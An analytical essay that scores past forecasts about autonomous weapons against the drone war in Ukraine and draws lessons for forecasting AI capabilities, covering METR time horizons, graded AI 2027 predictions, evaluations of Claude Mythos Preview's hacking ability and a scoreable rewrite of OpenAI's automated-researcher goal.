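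The claim about a third revolution has a different problem in that its meaning has broadened, which makes the forecast much easier to get right. In Al Jazeera's *What Do Ukraine's Robot Soldiers Mean For The Future Of Warfare*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh, one of the letter's organisers, applies it to AI-driven military operations in general, not only to weapons that choose their own targets.

Predictions that a barrier would prevent or slow a development held up when money could not overcome the barrier. More money would not have given a drone in 2017 the judgement that Cummings described, or got a treaty through a body in which any state can block agreement. But Gilli and Gilli relied on a barrier that Ukraine could get around by buying Chinese parts.

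Some of the high scores in this group come from taking the safer side. Luu discusses the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people with extreme views. Luu thinks this approach is useful, but notes that it can never predict a big change until the change is already very likely.

### A non-expert's list for 2040

In 2020 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo listed the technologies he thought likely to be important in a conventional war in about 2040. He wanted to show what a 20-year lead in weapons might look like, because he thought advanced AI could give one side such a lead. Three people with relevant expertise had read his draft. He said he had no official expertise himself, and guessed that if he became an expert he would replace about a third of the list.

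Kokotajlo's weapons list is not in the main table, because people notice it partly for his later success. *Introducing AI 2027* describes the forecast of AI progress he published in 2021 as almost entirely right. Scoring the list with the others would mean choosing a forecast because its author had since done well, so the table below gives verdicts instead of content scores. With a 20-year horizon, the 30% rule allows six years either way, so an item would be on time if it happened between 2034 and 2046.

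| Item | What Kokotajlo expected | Record by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small kamikaze drones | Swarms run by software, at about $10,000 per drone | Millions of drones at about $500 each, nearly all with pilots | Mostly right, early |
| Trucks as drone carriers | Crews in civilian trucks launch drones, catch them and change their batteries | In June 2025 Ukraine launched one-way drones from trucks inside Russia, with its people far away | Mostly right, early |
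| Naval drones | Swarms of small submarines, some of them kamikazes, blockade coasts | Explosive boats on the surface helped break a blockade | Mostly right, early |
| Small armed ground robots | Automatic gun turrets on wheels | Used in combat, mostly under remote control | Partly right so far |
| 3D printers | Armies redesign and print equipment within days | Drone builders print some parts, but buy most of them | Partly right so far |
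| Self-aiming rifles | Infantry fire accurately without leaving cover | Not in widespread use | Open |
| Balloon bombs | Huge numbers of steerable balloons drop guided bombs | Not in large-scale use | Open |
| Troop-carrying rockets | Soldiers or drones land anywhere with about 20 minutes' warning | Nobody has used them in war | Open |
| Lasers and exoskeletons | Neither will be decisive | Neither has been decisive | Right so far |

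Kokotajlo relied mostly on prices and prototypes. He calculated that 1,000 kamikaze drones would cost about as much as a tank, and he noted where armies were already testing something similar. His price estimate was about 20 times too high, partly because he expected the computer to be the most expensive component, whereas a piloted drone needs very little computing. After watching combat footage from Ukraine, he commented that the drones looked devastating even though no AI was steering them.

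The naval forecast was right about small explosive craft but wrong about many of the details. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a Ukrainian drone boat, again under human control, also shot down two Russian fighter jets with missiles in May 2025.

The weapons in the early hits needed only products that factories already made, such as hobby drones, trucks and speedboats. Self-aiming rifles and troop-carrying rockets depend on much harder engineering. Balloons don't, but perhaps they are absent because armies that can buy a Shahed for tens of thousands of dollars have little use for a weapon that drifts slowly towards its target.

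Kokotajlo's most serious omission was jamming. When a reader complained that he had skipped topics experts discuss heavily, he replied that he had considered writing about jamming and didn't know why he hadn't. Someone relying on his list would have been unprepared for much of what happened to drones in Ukraine. A specialist would have been less likely to leave out jamming, since the Defense Science Board had been warning about it since 2012. But in its studies the board seems to have overlooked cheap piloted drones, which Kokotajlo at least came close to predicting.

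The comments under the list show what some other educated people expected. One reader thought weapons would change even less by 2040 than they had between 2000 and 2020. Another thought swarms would fail against fixed defences of equal cost. A third expected almost everything on the list to be possible after a few years of development, which was closer to what happened with the drones and boats than Kokotajlo's date. Three comments are a very small baseline, but most forecasts about autonomous weapons have no baseline to compare them with.

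### What older forecasts show

In 2018, O'Hanlon graded the forecasts he had made in 2000 for 29 technologies. He had expected revolutionary progress in two, high progress in eight and moderate progress in 19. He kept both revolutionary ratings, for computer hardware and software, and 17 of the 19 moderate ones. He changed all eight high ratings, lowering seven to moderate and raising robotics to revolutionary.

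O'Hanlon did well on computers and on mature technologies such as engines and armour, but he was wrong every time he predicted something in between. He also graded his own forecasts, and the grades are loose enough that he could have been generous. He thinks he missed the rise of robotics because he studied technologies one at a time and overlooked what people could do by combining them. The FPV drone, for example, combines cameras, batteries, radios and explosives, all of which existed long before 2022.

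Albright also found that forecasts about computers and communication did best in a 1967 list of 100 innovations by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists "pervasive business use of computers" among the four best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation and cheap, reasonably effective missile defence among the four worst. About 45% of the list came true, although Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected 90–95%.

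These results support forecasting by extending trends in electronics, but the successful forecasts were mostly about computers and communication links becoming cheap and common. The forecasts that failed in Ukraine were about software taking over a soldier's job, which is a different kind of claim even though it also involves computers.

Tetlock is a psychologist known for testing experts' predictions. He, Karvetski and other colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. This may be because a nuclear programme needs large, specialised facilities that an expert can follow for years, whereas a border can move after one crisis. Gilli and Gilli's argument would have suited nuclear weapons better than drones, which volunteers could build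 at home.

In Tetlock's earlier project, which ran for almost 20 years, experts rated how likely each of three outcomes was, as Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts had trouble beating forecasters from other fields and simple extrapolation. Tetlock and colleagues also correct the claim, which people often repeat, that the project showed experts did no better than chimps throwing darts.

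Results vary more across studies of futurists, partly because the studies use different scoring methods. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy. Luu checked the list of predictions behind that figure and got 7%. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, rates Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", based on other people's scoring of different predictions. Luu objects that this assessment counts "weakly true" predictions as successes.

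Karnofsky also commissioned a study of predictions that three science fiction writers made in their non-fiction. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half of their predictions right, and Robert Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky was more impressed by Asimov than by Clarke, because Asimov's correct predictions seemed less obvious. A reader of Karnofsky's article objected that the study had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel was much less than fifty years away.

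Luu found that the more accurate predictors knew their subject deeply and examined their own mistakes, while the worst ones applied one or two big ideas to everything. Kokotajlo is a partial exception, because he did fairly well without being an expert, though he did go back and check his list. In the weapons forecasts, the big idea was often autonomy. Twelve of the 37 forecasts scored 0.25 or less, and eight of those twelve predicted that autonomous weapons would spread or that armies would depend on autonomy.

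### Whether one war can rank methods

One war and 37 linked forecasts are not enough to rank six ways of reasoning. The largest groups have eight forecasts each, and the smallest has three. Six of the 37 come from Scharre or other publications of his think tank, CNAS, and another five from the 2015 open letter. The eight low scores for autonomy are closer to one mistake than to eight, because they have much the same cause. Human pilots remained cheaper and more useful than many people expected.

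The labels are also open to dispute. Hammes's forecast about 3D printing is classed here as an electronics trend, but it started from a real printed drone. If it were moved to the prototype group, it would have the lowest score there. The same person chose the labels and the scores, already knowing how the war had gone.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that very few studies can show which factors made forecasts accurate. Four of the six arguments from barriers scored at least 0.75, but those four needed only a demonstration or use in combat. The other two were about routine use and scored 0.25 and 0.5, so the method may have had little effect on the scores.

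The scores also depend on events that could have gone differently. If Kyiv had fallen in the first week of the invasion, there might have been no long drone war, and Horowitz and colleagues would probably have scored 1. Tetlock and colleagues tested their own results with similar hypotheticals. Specialists' advantage grew when the researchers assumed that Iran had got the bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed that there had been a nuclear war.

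A weaker conclusion still holds because it depends on tracing individual mistakes, not on comparing groups. Many forecasters correctly saw that a technology was possible, cheap or needed, then wrongly assumed that armies would adopt it widely. They made this mistake whether they started from prices, military needs or frightening scenarios. The pattern fits older evidence that forecasters predict technology better than its effects.

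Ranking the ways of reasoning by accuracy would require many more forecasts, and researchers would have to label the reasoning before looking at the outcomes. Some of the material may already exist. Lawrence's *Two ARL Reports* lists two further collections of data on long-range military forecasting that Kott compiled in 2019 and 2020.

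## What this means for forecasting AI capabilities

Many forecasters of autonomous weapons predicted too early a date for armies to rely on them. Forecasters of AI in general have also underestimated what the systems would be able to do.

### How forecasters have done on AI

A tournament in 2022 put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 169 people. Some were specialists, and the rest were "superforecasters", who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that happened. It comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scores the first 38 questions to have an answer.

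| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Someone who gave the gold medal a 2.3% chance gets a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%. The four mistakes aren't independent, because language models improved faster than most people expected, and this affected all four answers.

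The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The AI questions were about whether a single system could pass a test, whereas the carbon result depended on how much equipment companies would build and run. This looks like the pattern with drones, where forecasters predicted demonstrations better than routine use. It could also mean that software develops faster than heavy machinery, and four AI questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

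Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Their accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the probability they gave to a catastrophe by 2100, so a good short-term record is little help in deciding whose warnings to believe.

A separate biosecurity study by the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had crossed one critical threshold in early 2025, which most of the experts had not expected until 2030.

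Forecasters who follow AI closely have mixed records. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts, most of them for the following 12 months. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast AGI (AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as still undecided.

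### Test scores and daily work

Kokotajlo and others, who published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, have also graded their own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure averages over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

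The accuracy of their forecasts varied by threshold. They expected AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. They expected the leading company's annualized revenue to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. They also correctly predicted that AI personal assistants would struggle to get widespread use. This partly reverses the pattern with drones, since sales ran slightly ahead of forecast while a test score fell behind it, perhaps because customers were paying for help that did not depend on another ten points on the benchmark. A forecast that "AI will advance quickly" would have been right or wrong in 2025 depending on which of these measures was used.

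The grades can also change. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project thought AI was speeding up AI research less than the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. The scenario predicted a speed-up of 1.9 times by the end of 2026. In November METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported on what it had seen inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding as progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and puts this several months ahead of AI 2027. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Outsiders also can't check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

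METR is better known for measuring how long a task AI can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff time skilled people on a set of software tasks, give the same tasks to an AI agent, and fit a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Its success can still vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

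*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that was unusually easy to score. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast looked much too low.

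Even this forecast has proved hard to score. METR warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and nearly all of Cotra's range was above that. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure in November with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is at the top of Cotra's range, but the tasks were different from the ones Cotra had in mind.

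The doubling time may be safer to forecast than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon measured as a 40-hour working week could really be anything from 17 to 92 hours. But doublings aren't all equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

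The horizons are much shorter in ordinary work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). If 46% is close enough to half, the 50% horizon inside OpenAI was about three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

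The gap is wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates METR's figures to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratio falls to 33.

Some of this gap probably arises because researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, and some of the tasks may be impossible for anyone. METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs, and results that a computer can check more easily. Still, an army that depends on a weapon, or a manager who doesn't check the work, needs a success rate closer to 80% than 50%. A forecaster who writes that AI "will do a week's work" should say which tasks and how reliably, because on these numbers the forecast could be off by a factor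 of 100.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it considered so good at hacking that the company started Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw in software from working out how to exploit one that is already known.

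For the second skill, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The model's contribution to finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so companies were also searching much harder.

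Older tools might have found many of the same flaws as Mythos Preview. A start-up called AISLE said that even some small, openly available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

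This is a little like the fibre-optic cable, which gave armies a cheaper way to counter jamming than software that could replace the pilot. A forecaster who looked only at the benchmark would have overestimated how much the best model would change what defenders could find. Unlike the cable, which kept a person in control, the substitutes for Mythos Preview were other AI systems, so they reduced the advantage of having the newest model but not the use of AI.

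Epoch AI thinks the practical gain may have come mainly from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Suppose an older tool reports 100 possible flaws, of which 20 are real, and an engineer needs two hours to check each one, or 200 hours in total. If a better model reports only 25, including the same 20 real flaws, checking takes 50 hours. The better model finds no additional flaws, but the team can check four times as much software in the same time. A forecast of the number of flaws found on a fixed computing budget would not capture this benefit.

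People who felt threatened were also more willing to put up with the cost and trouble of a new tool. Glasswing's members had the model on 7 April, and by May they were recording more than three times as many serious flaws as in 2025. Shortages of shells and soldiers similarly pushed Ukraine to use drones. This urgency made each tool's effect harder to measure, because money and effort rose at the same time.

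*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, according to a passage from the institute's paper quoted in a Hacker News thread, *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model also lost no marks for setting off alarms. The journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

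Tests of drones have the same weakness if they leave out decoys and camouflage. In hacking, defenders can monitor their networks, block an intruder and repair the flaw, perhaps with the help of the same model. Static tests will therefore often exaggerate what an attacker can do. They may occasionally understate it, since a real attacker can try thousands of poorly defended targets and needs only one to fail.

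This caution applies much less to problems without an opponent. Mathematical Olympiad problems do not get harder because an AI has learned to solve last year's. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament would have made a larger error if they had lowered their forecasts of AI's mathematical ability to allow for difficulties that only an opponent creates.

### Whether software has the same delays

There is a good argument that the delays seen with drones won't recur with most AI. An army that wants another 10,000 FPV drones needs frames, motors, radios, trained pilots and people to carry the equipment to the front, but a company can offer a new AI model to all its customers on the day it decides to release it. The AI Futures Project quotes a company statement from September 2025 that use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had grown more than tenfold in three months. Ukraine's drone output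 almost tripled between 2023 and 2024. This comparison somewhat overstates software's advantage, since almost any popular product grows quickly when it is new.

The delays could shorten for weapons as well. Once a drone carries a camera and chip good enough for terminal guidance, letting it choose targets may need little more than new software. An army that trusted the software could then update thousands of drones within days. Target selection by machine was rare until 2026, but that may be a poor guide to the future because the delay may already be over.

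However, organisations can be slow to use software they already have. Anyone who wanted an AI personal assistant in 2025 could get one, but most people didn't. In a randomised trial METR ran that year, open-source developers took longer when they could use AI tools. The Ukrainian units that gave up on AI-guided drones in 2024 had a similar experience. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, so even a finished model may not reach everyone at once.

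Work that needs judgement may remain a barrier for longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. It also reports that newer models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this task in a year, so the barrier may not last.

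Software depends on hardware as well. Udinmwen reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, far more than most employers would pay. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that AI research had already become about twice as fast without running short of computing power for experiments. This counts against the strongest claims that such a shortage will hold research back, though Davidson still thinks one could appear later.

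The length of the delay probably depends on the user. An AI company can try a new model on its own code the same day, and automatic tests will catch many of the mistakes. A hospital has to worry about patients, regulators and old computer systems, and may not find out for months that something went wrong. Software may spread faster than drones did because it is easier to deliver, or more slowly because few organisations are as desperate as an army that is losing ground. The war gives no reliable number of years to add to a forecast about AI, but it is a reason to ask, for each forecast, who has to change what they do before it comes true.

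The AI forecasting records above have three weaknesses. Several are self-graded, people are more likely to publish grades for famous forecasts than for obscure ones, and most of the records cover only a year or two. The drone forecasts had between six and fourteen years to come true or fail, long enough for an early verdict to change several times.

### One forecast rewritten

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". The company defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

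"Can" sets a low bar because a few successes would meet it. A reader who pictured a reliable intern would have expected better than 46% on tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI also set the goal, measured the result and announced it. It could judge its 2028 forecast the same way unless someone first defines what would count as success. Here is one way to define it.

| Part | OpenAI's version | A version that can be scored |
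|---|---|---|
| Event | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | An OpenAI system succeeds at 20 or more of 40 research tasks, each of which took a skilled researcher about 80 hours |
| Threshold | Not stated | Demonstrated |
| Date | March 2028 | 31 March 2028 |
| Probability | None | 35% |
| Judge | Not stated | Three outside researchers with no financial stake in OpenAI |

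Outside evaluators would draw the 40 tasks at random from projects that OpenAI's staff finished after the system's training ended. That way the company couldn't pick the tasks its system does best, and the system couldn't have learned the answers in training. People could set each task and read the result, but couldn't help the system in between. Judges would compare the system's work with the researcher's without knowing which was which. The system would succeed on a task if they judged its work at least as useful.

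Even with forty tasks, a system that would succeed at 45% of such tasks in the long run has about a three in ten chance of passing by luck. More tasks would reduce that risk, but judging them would take a great deal of expert time.

The 35% is a judgement informed by some arithmetic. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would double about four and a half times in the little over 16 months between METR's latest update and the deadline, growing about 23-fold. That would take it from roughly three hours on OpenAI's own tasks to 69 hours, slightly short of 80. Naam finds that horizons inside OpenAI have been growing much more slowly than METR's trend implies, which lowers the odds, but AI is also speeding up AI research, which raises them. A 35% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.42 if the event happens and 0.12 if it doesn't.

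The forecast also needs a rule for missing evidence, since an AI company can refuse access or redact the results, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. In that case the forecast should get no score. If a refusal counted as a failure, the forecast would partly be predicting whether the company would keep its results secret.

This forecast also covers only a demonstration. Someone who expects AI to routinely do most of OpenAI's research should write a separate forecast with its own date and probability, and say what the company's researchers would do instead.
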